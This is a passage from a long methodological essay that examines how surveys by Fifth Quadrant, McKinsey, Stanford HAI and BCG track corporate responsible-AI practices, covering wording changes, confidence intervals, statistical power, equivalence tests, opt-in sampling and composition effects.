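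It did mark three individual practices as up 11 to 13 points since 2022. The change in the sample explains only a little of this. About 11% of the 2022 sample only intended to adopt AI, and even if none of those organisations had a given practice, leaving them out would raise a 25% share to only 28%. The change in wording is a bigger worry, because the 2022 list referred to materials "to aid decision making processes" and the 2024 list to materials that explain an AI system's inputs and decisions.

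The break between 2024 and 2025 is much milder. Fifth Quadrant added seven practices to match a new voluntary government standard, and it compares the 2025 mean of 43 with the 44 it had published a year earlier, without recalculating either figure on the other year's list. A firm that had done all 38 practices in 2024, and none of the seven new ones by 2025, would fall from 100 to about 84 without having dropped anything. But the new list barely changes the average, because the new practices were about as common (33%) as the old ones (32%).

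The 38 older practices can still be compared one by one, with attention to the wording. The item on testing used the phrase "rigorous testing and validation" in 2024 and "regular rigorous testing" in 2025. The newer wording is stricter, and some firms that tested once would have to change their answer. The share still rose from 31% to 34%, so the stricter wording can't explain the increase.

In October 2025, as Fifth Quadrant notes, the National AI Centre replaced the standard's ten guardrails with six essential practices. If the survey's list changes again to match, readers will need the 38 practices kept intact to compare results across years.

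### Breaks in McKinsey's two series

From 2019 to 2022, McKinsey's general survey asked about the risks of any kind of AI. In 2023, when McKinsey also began to chart generative-AI use separately, the survey asked instead about the risks of generative AI. Suppose a retailer has a generative-AI chatbot and an older model that forecasts demand for sofas, and checks only the older model for errors. It would have ticked "inaccuracy" under the old wording but not under the new one.

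McKinsey can't recalculate the earlier years, because it never asked those respondents which kind of system they had in mind. The waves on AI in general can be compared with each other, as can the waves on generative AI if they have the same base, but a single trend line through both would be misleading.

Tinkoff and colleagues again ask about AI-related risks in general, and sensibly give the 2026 results without a trend. Their list has 15 risks, including two kinds of cybersecurity risk and one for unauthorised or unintended actions. According to the trade site IT Brief UK, organisations in McKinsey's 2025 survey were acting on an average of four risks. A firm that once ticked one box for cybersecurity could now tick two, raising its count by one even though its security team had done nothing new. Shares for individual risks with unchanged names, such as inaccuracy, are safer to compare.

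McKinsey's figure for AI use, the usual denominator for its practice questions, also can't be compared across all years. Tinkoff and colleagues plot it as one line and explain the definitions in a footnote. In 2017, AI use meant having AI in a core part of the business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019, it meant building at least one AI capability into a process or product. From 2020 it meant adopting AI in at least one business function, and from 2025 it meant using AI regularly in at least one function. The figure rose from 20% to 47% at the first change of definition, and nobody can tell how much of that increase is real. The rise from 50% in 2020 to 78% in 2024 is more reliable because the definition stayed the same.

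In 2025, McKinsey's trust survey scored organisations on strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model. In 2026, McKinsey replaced "operating model" with "governance" and added a fifth dimension, on controls for AI agents. It reports that the average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but doesn't say whether it recalculated the 2025 figure or whether governance covers the same questions as operating model did.

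The new dimension, agent controls, probably didn't cause the rise. McKinsey lists it among the areas that lag behind, so including it should lower the average. If the overall score is a plain average of the five dimensions, and agent controls scored 2.0, then the other four averaged about 2.4, and the increase on the older dimensions was slightly larger than the published one. Comparing both years' scores for each of the three dimensions whose names didn't change would resolve most of the uncertainty.

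### Keeping a series usable

Survey designers can't keep a questionnaire unchanged for ten years, because some practices become obsolete and new ones appear. They can keep a fixed core of perhaps 10 or 15 items, with the same wording and the same base of respondents in every wave, and calculate the headline score from those alone. New items go into a separate module with its own score. If the designers later move some of these items into the core, they should recalculate the headline score for every wave that included them and publish the old and new versions side by side.

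When the wording has to change, researchers can run an overlap year, in which a random half of the sample gets the old question and the other half gets the new one. If 40% say yes to "Do you red-team?" and 22% say yes to "Do you red-team before each release?", the 18-point gap estimates the effect of the wording alone, and researchers can allow for it when they compare later waves with earlier ones. With a sample the size of the Australian one, though, that estimate would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and it could be out of date a few years later as more firms moved up the ladder. Using a ladder in every wave is cheaper and more precise, because each respondent's answer shows whether the firm meets the loose definition, the strict one or both.

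Outsiders can check any of this only if the publisher releases the full questionnaire, the rules for who gets which question, and the results for each item. Because Fifth Quadrant published item-by-item results, anyone can rescore its index with plans left out. Reuel and colleagues published their questions and the rules for skipping them, which is more than most company surveys provide. But the question numbers in their scoring rules don't match the published questionnaire, so anyone repeating the survey would have to work out which questions the rules refer to. For example, the rules list question 14 as a measure of organisational maturity, but question 14 in the questionnaire is about plans to adopt AI.

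These rules are hard to apply to evaluations of AI agents, since few surveys asked about them before 2024. The Australian index includes an item on oversight measures that reflect "the self-learning or autonomous nature of the AI system", and the share was 23% in both 2024 and 2025. The item may not work as a core item, even with the same wording, because Fifth Quadrant only added AI agents to its list of technologies in 2025, when 37% of organisations used them. A respondent in 2024 may have been thinking of a recommendation system that learns from sales, and a respondent in 2025 of an agent that books deliveries. Because the item also went to all respondents, not just agent users, the published totals are consistent with anything from zero to about 62% of agent users having such oversight.

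A more general core item, such as "Before a new version of an AI system goes live, do you test it against written criteria?", would have lasted better because it makes sense for both a chatbot in 2022 and an agent in 2026. The agent module can then cover what is new. If the retailer lets its chatbot issue refunds, the old test of 500 customer questions will show whether the chatbot describes the refund policy correctly, but not whether it refunds orders that don't qualify. So the module should ask whether the firm tests its agents' actions as well as the text they write.

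An overlap year can't provide data for the years before the survey first asked about agents. Researchers should leave those years blank, because entering zeros would make the first real result look like a sudden surge. They also need a fixed definition of "agent". Tinkoff and colleagues, for example, list chatbots and agents separately, but the retailer's refund chatbot could be both.

The group of firms that use agents will keep changing in any case. Tinkoff and colleagues found that, among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in one year. New users can lower the share of agent users that run evaluations even as more firms run them, so from its first wave a survey should report the share running evaluations both among agent users and among all firms.

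## Testing whether a change between waves is real

Two waves of a survey would give slightly different results even if the questions and every firm's practices stayed the same, because each wave reaches different firms. The Australian Responsible AI Index is a good series for estimating the size of this effect because Fifth Quadrant publishes the number of firms behind most of its percentages.

Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 decision makers in March and April for the 2024 wave and 418 in April and early May for the 2025 wave. It drew both samples from a business online panel.

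### The index since 2021

| Wave | Organisations | Mean score out of 100 | Share in the top segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old scoring | 416 | 61.6 | 8% |
| 2022, old scoring | 439 | 62.1 | 3% |
| 2024, new scoring | 413 | 44 | 8% |
| 2025, new scoring | 418 | 43 | 12% |

Because the scoring changed, the only meaningful comparisons are between 2021 and 2022 and between 2024 and 2025. The mean rose slightly from 2021 to 2022 while the top segment shrank by several points, and the opposite happened from 2024 to 2025, when the mean fell slightly and the top segment grew by several points.

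The full counts for the last two waves are:

| Segment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging (0 to 24) | 66 (16.0%) | 70 (16.7%) |
| Developing (25 to 49) | 199 (48.2%) | 201 (48.1%) |
| Implementing (50 to 69) | 115 (27.8%) | 97 (23.2%) |
| Leading (70 to 100) | 33 (8.0%) | 50 (12.0%) |

These counts are the same in both reports, apart from misprints. Some footnotes in the 2025 report list 766 firms in the 2024 Emerging segment, but only 66 would fit the total of 413.

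Readers could use this table to argue for either growth or stalling. The number of Leading firms rose from 33 to 50, but the number of firms scoring 50 or more, which combines Implementing and Leading, went from 148 to 147. The combined total barely changed because Implementing lost 18 firms.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) reports the one-point decline in the mean and, in the next sentence, presents the growth in Leading firms as good news. The publicity left out the decline. Fifth Quadrant's press release, *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025), announced a "4% rise" in organisations reaching the Leading stage. The rise was 4 percentage points, which made the Leading share about 50% larger. The trade site HCAMag ran the story under the headline *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*,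 although the index measures responsible AI practices, not how much AI firms use.

Another apparent increase comes from a longer list of practices. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), Leading firms had implemented 28 practices on average. The average rose to 32 or 33 in 2025, but the list also grew from 38 practices to 45, so the share they had implemented went from about 74% to about 72%. The average within a segment is a poor measure of progress anyway, because a firm has to score at least 70 to count as Leading.

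### How far chance can move a percentage

If both samples were random, the standard error of the difference between two shares would measure how much that difference varies by chance:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two waves, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimated change gives a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated both surveys many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true change.

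For the Leading segment, the standard error of the change is √[0.080 × 0.920/413 + 0.120 × 0.880/418], or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 4.0-point rise therefore runs from −0.1 to 8.0 points, so the rise narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The interval includes both no growth and a doubling of the share.

For firms scoring 50 or more, the share went from 35.8% to 35.2%. The standard error of that change is 3.3 points, so the interval runs from about −7 to +6 points. This range is consistent with a serious decline, no change, or a rise larger than the one in the Leading segment.

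The mean is more precise because it uses each firm's whole score, not just whether the score is above or below a cutoff. Fifth Quadrant doesn't publish the spread of the scores, but the 2025 segment averages (16, 37, 57 and 81) imply a standard deviation of about 20 points. The standard error of the change in the mean is then about 1.4 points, and the one-point fall has a confidence interval of roughly −3.7 to +1.7. The published means are rounded to whole numbers, so the fall before rounding could be anywhere from just above zero to just under two points.

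The number of results someone looked at before choosing one also matters. The Leading segment drew attention because it had moved in the welcome direction. A chi-squared test of all four segments together gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that if nothing had changed, random samples would still differ at least this much about one time in six.

The individual practices raise the same problem. With 38 practices in both waves, chance alone would push about two outside their 95% margins. Three moved that far, all upwards. The share of organisations with an AI risk or governance committee rose from 26% to 33%, the share monitoring outcomes for customers or employees rose from 25% to 32%, and the share using tools to mitigate bias rose from 28% to 39%. The first two rises could easily be due to chance. The rise in bias tools has an interval of about 5 to 17 points and would probably remain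 significant after correcting for 38 comparisons, though it is close enough that rounding in the published figures could change the result. It is the best evidence in the index that a particular practice spread between the two waves.

The older waves contain a clearer change. The top segment shrank from 33 of 416 organisations in 2021 to 15 of 439 in 2022, and the interval for the change in its share is about −8 to −1 percentage points. Fifth Quadrant's *2022 Responsible AI Index Executive Summary* (2022) correctly described the mean as unchanged.

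### Why a non-significant change doesn't prove a stall

A non-significant difference between a survey of 148 firms and a later survey of 147 doesn't show that progress has stalled, though concluding that it does is a very common mistake. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that a search of a psychology journal for the words "no effect" found 108 articles, almost all of which based the claim only on a non-significant result.

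A non-significant result can mean that little changed, or that the survey was too small to detect a change. Researchers can work out in advance which is more likely by calculating the survey's power, its chance of producing a significant result if a change of a given size really happened. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each wave needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

respondents, where p is the share and d is the change to detect. At a share near 35%, detecting a change of 5 points takes about 1,430 respondents per wave. The index had fewer than a third of that. If the share of firms scoring 50 or more had really risen by 5 points, the index would have had only about a one-in-three chance of showing it as significant. It would take a change of about 9 points to reach 80% power.

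The required sample grows quickly as the change gets smaller, because d is squared. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 360 respondents per wave, and detecting a 3-point change takes nearly 4,000. Few business surveys have the budget for that many, so a single year's comparison will usually miss slow growth. Comparing waves several years apart makes slow growth easier to detect. If adoption rises by 3 points a year, it will have risen 9 points after three years, which a survey of the index's size would probably detect, as long as the questions stayed the same.

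A panel also helps, because a firm's answers tend to be similar from year to year, so comparing each firm with itself removes some of the noise. In the UK cyber security panel, the rates at which firms started and stopped assessing suppliers imply a correlation of about 0.5 between one year's answer and the next. At that correlation, a panel of about 715 firms that answered both times could detect the same change as two separate samples of 1,430 firms each.

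### Testing for a stall directly

Equivalence testing reverses the usual question. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that nothing changed and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a change large enough to matter took place, and looks for evidence against that. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, set out the usual method, which is known as two one-sided tests:

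1. Choose the smallest change that would matter, for example 5 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a rise of 5 points or more.
3. Test whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more.
4. If both tests succeed, conclude that any change was too small to matter.

Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5, so checking the interval is enough. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end.

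The ordinary test and the equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. A change can be significant and large enough to matter, significant but too small to matter, not significant and demonstrably too small to matter, or what Lakens calls "undetermined", when the data are compatible with both no change and a change large enough to matter.

The 90% interval for the change in the share of firms scoring 50 or more runs from −6.1 to +4.8 points. Its lower end is below −5, so the result is undetermined. The index doesn't show that the share stayed about the same, because it could have fallen by 6 points.

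However, a stall only requires that adoption didn't rise by an amount that would matter, so a decline would also count. Lakens notes that researchers with a prediction in one direction can run just the test against the upper bound. The upper end of the interval is 4.8, so the data rule out a rise of 5 points but not a rise of 4. Researchers could fairly claim this as some evidence of a stall only if they had chosen the 5-point threshold before seeing the results.

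The mean supports the claim more strongly. Its 90% interval runs from about −3.3 to +1.3, so a rise of three points or more is unlikely, even allowing a point for rounding. A firm gains about two points for each of the 45 practices it completes, so the average firm probably added no more than one practice. For the Leading segment, the 90% interval is 0.6 to 7.4 points, which is consistent with a rise of 5 points or one too small to matter.

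The conclusion therefore depends on the smallest change that matters, which statistics can't determine. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change a decision, and publishing the threshold with the reasons for it. Suppose 35% of AI-using firms score at least 50, and a government wants to raise that share to 60% within five years. That requires an average rise of 5 percentage points a year, so a smaller rise in any year puts the target at risk. A regulator concerned with a few dangerous uses of AI might care about much smaller changes.

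Lakens suggests that researchers who have no practical threshold use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That may be reasonable in a psychology laboratory, but it would be a bad rule here. For a survey of the index's size, the threshold would be about 9 points, so a real rise of 8 points in one year would count as too small to matter. A publisher that paid for a smaller sample could dismiss even larger rises.

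Showing that practice has stalled also takes a fairly large sample. If the true share stayed at 35%, researchers would need about 1,560 firms per wave for an 80% chance of showing that it changed by less than 5 points in either direction. They would need about 1,130 per wave for the same chance of showing only that it rose by less than 5 points.

### Samples that aren't random

All of these formulas assume that chance decided which firms took part. In an opt-in panel, people sign up and choose which surveys to answer, and the researchers do not draw names from a complete list of firms. Without such a list, it is hard even to define which people a sample has missed, as OPRE (2024), a US government research office, explains for household surveys.

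*TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), asks for estimates of sampling error from surveys based on probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Conference slides by the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quote an AAPOR statement that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. But AAPOR guidance (2016) lists the simple random sample formula among four common ways to describe the precision of non-random samples. The practical compromise is to calculate the interval and treat it as the minimum uncertainty in the result.

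The extra error can be large. Pew Research Center (2023) compared survey estimates for US adults with 28 benchmarks, many of them from government statistics. Estimates from probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and those from opt-in samples by 5.8. Nobody has run a similar check for Australian firms that use AI, and the error in business panels could be larger or smaller.

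For a trend, though, only the change in the error matters. Suppose the panel attracts keen firms and always overstates adoption by 6 points. Both waves are then 6 points too high, but the difference between them is correct. If the overstatement grows from 4 points to 8, the survey shows a false rise of 4 points, as large as the rise in Leading firms.

Some evidence suggests that the makeup of the Australian sample changed. The share of organisations with an Australian head office in Victoria or Tasmania rose from 24% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. If the true share had stayed the same, random samples of this size would almost never differ by 13 points. Companies surely didn't relocate in such numbers, so the panel probably reached a different mix of firms. Location may have nothing to do with responsible AI, but if the mix shifted this much on location, it could also have shifted on things nobody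 measured, such as respondents' interest in AI governance.

Weighting can correct for changes in the characteristics that researchers measure. In another survey for the National AI Centre, Fifth Quadrant polls at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses each month. According to *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026), it weights each wave by industry, state and number of employees to match the national distribution of businesses. This corrects for a change in where respondents are located, but not for a change in how interested they are.

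Saadeldin reports that 43% of these businesses had adopted AI in the quarter to February 2026, a "marginal decline" from 45% in the quarter before. Even with about 1,200 responses in each quarter, the confidence interval for that change runs from roughly −6 to +2 points. Weighting usually widens the interval because it increases the variance, by a factor called the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 would raise the number of respondents needed per wave from 1,430 to about 2,150.

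### When the mix of firms changes

Even with perfectly representative samples, a change in the mix of firms using AI can hide progress, which is called a composition effect. Suppose firms with long experience of AI score 50 on average in the first wave and newcomers score 40. By the second wave each group has improved by a point, but newcomers have grown from 60% of firms using AI to 75%, so the overall average falls from 44 to 43.5.

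| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced firms | 40% of firms, mean score 50 | 25% of firms, mean score 51 |
| Newcomers | 60% of firms, mean score 40 | 75% of firms, mean score 41 |
| All firms | 44 | 43.5 |

Both groups got better and the overall mean fell. To separate the two causes, researchers can split the change in the mean into a part that comes from the scores and a part that comes from the mix:

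- Scores: multiply each group's change in score by its average share over the two waves, and add the results. Here that is 1 × 0.325 + 1 × 0.675 = +1.
- Mix: multiply the change in the experienced group's share by the average gap between the groups. Here that is −0.15 × 10 = −1.5.

Together they give −0.5, the fall in the mean.

This example resembles the explanation many people would give for the Australian result, since newer AI users did become more common there. Both reports break down scores by years of AI use for organisations already using AI (334 in 2024 and 351 in 2025), so this explanation can be tested. The 2024 scores below are derived from the changes shown in the 2025 report, and they match the more detailed breakdown published a year earlier.

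| Years of AI use | Share of AI users, 2024 | Share of AI users, 2025 | Mean score, 2024 | Mean score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 69% | 79% | 45 | 42 |
| 4 or more | 31% | 21% | 43 | 54 |

In the real figures, newer users' score fell by 3 points instead of rising slightly as in the invented example, while experienced users' score rose by 11. Weighted by each group's share, the fall takes about 2.2 points off the mean and the rise adds about 2.9. The change in the mix of users takes off about another 0.5, for a net rise of 0.2. Fifth Quadrant reports a fall from 45 to 44 for all AI users, and rounding in the published scores can account for the discrepancy.

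The estimated effect of the changing mix of users isn't robust, because the gap between newer and longer-standing users' scores changed so much. With the 2025 gap of 12 points, the growing share of newer users would have lowered the mean by 1.2 points. With the 2024 gap, it would have raised the mean by 0.2, because newer users scored higher that year. The changing mix is therefore a weak explanation for the flat average. Large changes in the two groups' scores, in opposite directions, explain it better if those changes are real.

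There are reasons to doubt the larger change, an 11-point jump among experienced firms. The samples were small, with about 104 of these firms in 2024 and 75 in 2025, though chance alone is still unlikely to produce a jump that large. But the experienced group should also grow as firms pass the four-year mark, and its share instead fell from 31% to 21%. Unless experienced users gave up AI, the number of firms using AI would have to rise by at least 45% in a year to cause that drop, which is possible during an AI boom. The panel may also have reached a different set of experienced firms, or respondents may have begun to count their years of AI use differently.

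Among firms with under four years of AI use, about 9% were Leading in both waves. Among more experienced firms, the share rose from about 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, or from roughly 10 organisations to 19. Much of the national rise in responsible AI pioneers therefore comes from a difference of about nine firms.

Fifth Quadrant concludes from the 2025 index that being larger and having used AI for longer both help an organisation to mature, and cites the 12-point gap between experienced and newer users. In the 2024 report, newer users scored slightly higher. Firms in their first year of AI use scored 46, while those with four to seven years scored 39, the lowest of the four groups. Only firms with more than seven years did clearly better, at 53, and there were fewer than 30 of them. Experience may well help, but a gap that reverses within a year is poor evidence that it does.

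In 2022, Fifth Quadrant did correct for a change in the mix of industries in its sample. Technology and telecommunications companies were overrepresented that year and had the highest average score of any industry, at 66.8, so Fifth Quadrant weighted the sample back to the 2021 mix. In the raw counts, 180 of 439 organisations (41%) were in the second-highest segment, but the published weighted share was 37%. Without the weights, that segment would have appeared to grow by 3 points instead of shrinking by 1.

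The 2024 and 2025 reports don't mention weighting, and their percentages match the raw counts. The smallest firms, with 20 to 99 employees, score lowest, and their share of the sample rose from 18% to 23%. Reweighting the 2025 sample to the 2024 mix of company sizes would have a small effect, raising the 2025 mean by about a quarter of a point. Correcting for industry and years of AI use as well would require the firm-level data, because both overlap with company size and with each other.

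### Why the self-assessment results don't extend the series

In 2026, Fifth Quadrant reported a mean score of 44 among the nearly 250 organisations that had used its online self-assessment tool. Because the 2025 index had produced a 43 with the same scoring, Fifth Quadrant concluded that 44 was "a fair reading of the national picture". Readers could easily mistake this figure for the latest wave of the index and describe the index as flat for a third time.

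The two groups share an average and not much else.

| | 2025 index | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 43 | 44 |
| Emerging | 17% | 31% |
| Leading | 12% | 21% |
| Engaged business leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Reviewed global best practice | 27% | 46% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Set up recourse for people harmed by an AI system | 30% | 21% |

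Scores at both ends of the scale are nearly twice as common in the self-assessment, and the extra low scores happen to cancel out the extra high ones. Differences this large would be very unlikely between two random samples from the same population. If the table showed a trend, the share of firms engaging their leaders on responsible AI would have almost doubled, while the share offering recourse would have fallen by nearly a third.

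A simpler explanation is that different organisations took part. Any organisation could use the tool, including ones too small or too new to AI for the index. A mix of worried and confident volunteers would produce scores at both ends of the scale. Many volunteers may come from companies where someone has already raised the subject with leadership.

More responses wouldn't fix this. With 2,500 volunteers, the random error would be about a third as large, but the result would still describe organisations that chose to assess themselves. The tool could give useful evidence of change if the same organisations came back each year and Fifth Quadrant compared each one's new score with its earlier one, though the findings would apply only to organisations of that kind.

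## What company-wide surveys found from 2019 to 2026

The Australian index covers only one country. McKinsey and BCG survey companies around the world, and their results look like a stall up to 2022 and growth over the next three years. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In every period, whether practice appears to have stalled depends a lot on whether one counts all companies that do some safety work or only those that do it thoroughly.

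### McKinsey's general survey

In December 2022, McKinsey called companies' efforts to mitigate AI risks "concerningly consistent" since 2019 and found little change in how many organisations recognised those risks. Its 2022 survey had 744 respondents from AI-using organisations. Two surveys of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 7 percentage points in a share near 35%, and McKinsey's weighting by national GDP probably raises that threshold. A real rise of one or two points a year could easily have gone undetected.

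This is still the best evidence for a stall in the plainest sense, but it is poor evidence that safety fell behind AI use, because AI use also fell in those years. It also shows little about how thorough that safety work was. McKinsey asked about more specific practices, including testing whether models are valid and monitoring them over time, but it reported only that the companies earning most from AI were more likely to do these things, not whether the practices became more common.

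The first sign of change is in McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025. Respondents were more likely than in early 2024 to say that their organisations were managing inaccuracy, cybersecurity and intellectual property risks from generative AI. (The chart's heading lists privacy instead of cybersecurity.) McKinsey collected these 1,491 responses in July 2024, so the increase took about half a year and happened eight months before publication.

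In that wave, McKinsey also asked how thoroughly companies check the output of generative AI. Of respondents whose organisations used it, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees reviewed a fifth or less. A company in either group could tick "inaccuracy" on the list of risks, so repeating this question every year would track the depth of companies' checking much better than the checklist can.

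IT Brief UK reported that organisations in McKinsey's 2025 survey were acting on an average of four AI risks, up from two in 2022. A longer list of risks may explain part of that increase, but probably not all of it.

The rise is also unlikely to come from a change in which organisations were counted. Many began using AI between those two surveys, and newcomers would normally pull the average down. The growth looks even larger when averaged over all organisations surveyed, including those that don't use AI. In 2022, half used AI and acted on an average of two risks, which is one per organisation surveyed. In 2025, 88% used AI and acted on an average of four, or about 3.5 per organisation surveyed. By this crude count, safety work grew faster than the share of organisations using AI. But "acting on a risk" can involve very little work, and the count ignores how many systems each organisation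 runs.

Tinkoff and colleagues' survey covered 97 countries in May and June 2026. They give no trend for risk mitigation, but their chart allows a rough check. Adding up the percentages of organisations that act on each risk gives the average number of risks an organisation acts on. For example, if half of organisations act on one risk and 30% act on another, the average is 0.8 risks.

The chart splits respondents into 92 "high performers", who say AI brings significant value and at least 5% of operating profit, and 1,429 others. It covers 15 risks, and the average number that high performers act on plus the average number that the others act on is about 8.5. High performers act on more risks, so the others must average less than 4.3. The others make up 94% of the sample, so the overall average in 2026 can't have been much above four, and it may have been lower.

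That suggests the growth after 2022 slowed or stopped. The evidence is weak because the "four" reported for 2025 could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 before rounding. But companies used AI more widely in the same year. Among organisations using AI, the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents whose organisations use it in three or more business functions rose from 51% to 56%. If the number of risks that companies act on didn't rise too, safety practice grew more slowly than AI use in 2026.

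McKinsey could test this more directly by comparing the answers of the 552 people who responded in both 2025 and 2026, but it has published nothing about how their answers on risk changed.

### The AI trust survey and its second publisher

The first wave of McKinsey's AI trust survey reached more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, and the second covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. On the survey's maturity scale, organisations at level one have developed basic practices, those at level two are integrating them, those at level three have all the necessary practices in place, and those at level four run a comprehensive and proactive programme.

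The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. In the second wave, only about 30% of organisations reached level three or higher in each of three areas: strategy, governance and controls for AI agents.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the same two averages as McKinsey because Stanford HAI and McKinsey ran the survey together. The index links to both of McKinsey's articles. It labels the waves 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey labels them 2025 and 2026, so someone who collected figures from both publishers could mistake two rounds of one survey for three years of data and two independent confirmations of progress.

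Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise in the average. Even if scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of a full level, the margin of error on the change would be only about 0.1. A shift between world regions can't explain the whole rise either, because the average went up in all four regions that Stanford HAI lists, by 0.1 in North America and by 0.3 or 0.4 in the others. (The survey has no respondents from China.)

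Changes in the mix of countries within a region are harder to rule out. For the first wave, McKinsey gave the United States a score of 2.4, while Stanford HAI gave North America 2.1. Unless the two calculated their averages differently, the region's other respondents scored much lower than the Americans, so a different mix of countries could noticeably move the regional average.

The type of respondent may also have changed, from leaders in many fields to specialists in AI governance, risk or investment. Specialists might know about more practices, or they might judge them more harshly.

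Stanford HAI's figures for individual risks show where the effort went:

| Risk | Actively mitigating, first wave | Actively mitigating, second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 53% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 50% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 46% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 38% | 40% |
| Equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |
| Explainability | 26% | 23% |
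| Physical safety | 9% | 5% |

With samples of 750 and 500, the 95% interval for the rise is about 11 to 21 points for inaccuracy and 2 to 14 points for cybersecurity. The interval for the fall in the fairness figure is about 2 to 12 points. Inaccuracy and cybersecurity are also among the risks that respondents to McKinsey's general survey most often said had already hurt their organisations.

The survey listed 13 risks in both waves. Adding up the percentages for those 13 shows that the average number of risks per organisation barely changed, from 3.6 in the first wave to 3.7 in the second. The second wave also asked about two new risks, resource misuse and unintended actions by AI systems. Including them would raise the second average to 4.2, but most of the apparent rise of 0.6 would come from the longer list.

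Organisations put more effort into two risks and less into fairness, while the total barely changed. This is consistent with the higher maturity score, because a company can handle the same four risks better than before, and the scale should reflect that.

These percentages also depend heavily on who answers. In this survey, 71% of organisations were working to reduce inaccuracy. In McKinsey's general survey a few months later, no more than 56% were working to reduce any single risk, even among the high performers. People who work on AI governance probably know of more safety work than other managers do, and companies that employ them probably do more of it.

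Stanford HAI also reports that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies "fell sharply" from 24% to 11%. The drop is too large to be chance, but the figure comes from a question about the effects of such policies, where "have not implemented RAI policies" was one possible answer. The percentages leave out people who selected nothing, and the second wave offered an additional answer, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A question about who is responsible for AI governance supports the direction of the change, with the share of organisations that had no function responsible for it falling from 9% to 5%.

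The index's chart shows that 17% of organisations gave AI-specific governance roles primary responsibility for AI governance, up from 14%. Stanford HAI misstates this in another of the index's headline figures, writing that such roles "grew 17% in 2025".

If a stall simply means that growth has stopped, this survey shows a stall in the number of risks that companies address, but not in their policies, which grew. It also shows a modest improvement in the depth of practice, as far as one can trust people's ratings of their own organisations. It can't show whether safety practice kept up with AI use. Stanford HAI concludes that responsible AI is falling behind deployment, but bases this on other evidence, such as rising incident counts and how rarely developers report results on safety benchmarks.

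### Confidence in handling incidents

Both publishers report that companies have become less confident in how they respond to AI incidents. The share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share rating it "good" fell from 39% to 24%.

Only organisations that had experienced an incident gave these ratings. They were 8% of the sample in each wave, or about 60 organisations in the first and 40 in the second. "Excellent" ratings therefore fell from roughly 17 organisations to 7, and the 95% interval for the change in their share runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 6. Combining the top two ratings gives a clearer result, a fall from 67% to 42% with an interval of about 6 to 44 points. The decline is probably real, but the samples are too small to estimate its size precisely.

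The ratings may have fallen because affected organisations were having more incidents. The share of them reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and a company that has had four is likely to rate itself lower than one that has had a single incident. Expectations may also have risen. The ratings come only from companies that had incidents, so they don't show how well prepared the other 92% are.

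McKinsey and Stanford HAI describe the same incident data differently, and both descriptions are accurate. McKinsey writes that incident frequency "remains stable", because 8% of organisations had an incident in each wave. Stanford HAI reports an increase, because the affected organisations had more incidents in the later wave.

### BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review

BCG's series seems to show both rapid growth and a near-stall:

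| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,093 | 1,240 | 1,221 |
| Organisations with a responsible AI programme | 52% | – | 85% |
| "Leaders" or "fully mature" organisations | 16% | 29% | 25% |

In an article on the 2025 survey, BCG compares that year only with 2022. It calls the rise in programmes "a big jump" and writes that the share of companies with fully mature frameworks "only increased slightly". BCG concludes from this that most organisations are adopting responsible AI superficially.

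The rise from 52% to 85% is far too large to be due to chance, but the wording changed. The 2022 figure covers organisations that had a programme in place, while the 2025 figure covers those "implementing" responsible AI. A company that has just started drafting a policy might fit the second description but not the first.

The ages of the programmes also raise doubts about the 2022 figure. In 2025, nearly a third of programmes were less than a year old and another 40% were between one and three years old. Only the remaining 28% or so already existed in 2022, which is about 24% of all organisations, yet 52% of organisations said in 2022 that they had a programme. Some companies may have relaunched their programmes after ChatGPT appeared and counted from the relaunch. Others may have dropped the original programme and started again later, or the 2022 respondents may have been generous about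 what counted as a programme. If the 2022 figure was too high, growth since then was larger than 33 points.

BCG's 2022 figure is still cited as if it were new. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Reuel and colleagues cite "a recent report" in which 52% of companies engage in some level of responsible AI, mostly with limited scale and scope. That matches BCG's result, which was nearly three years old by then.

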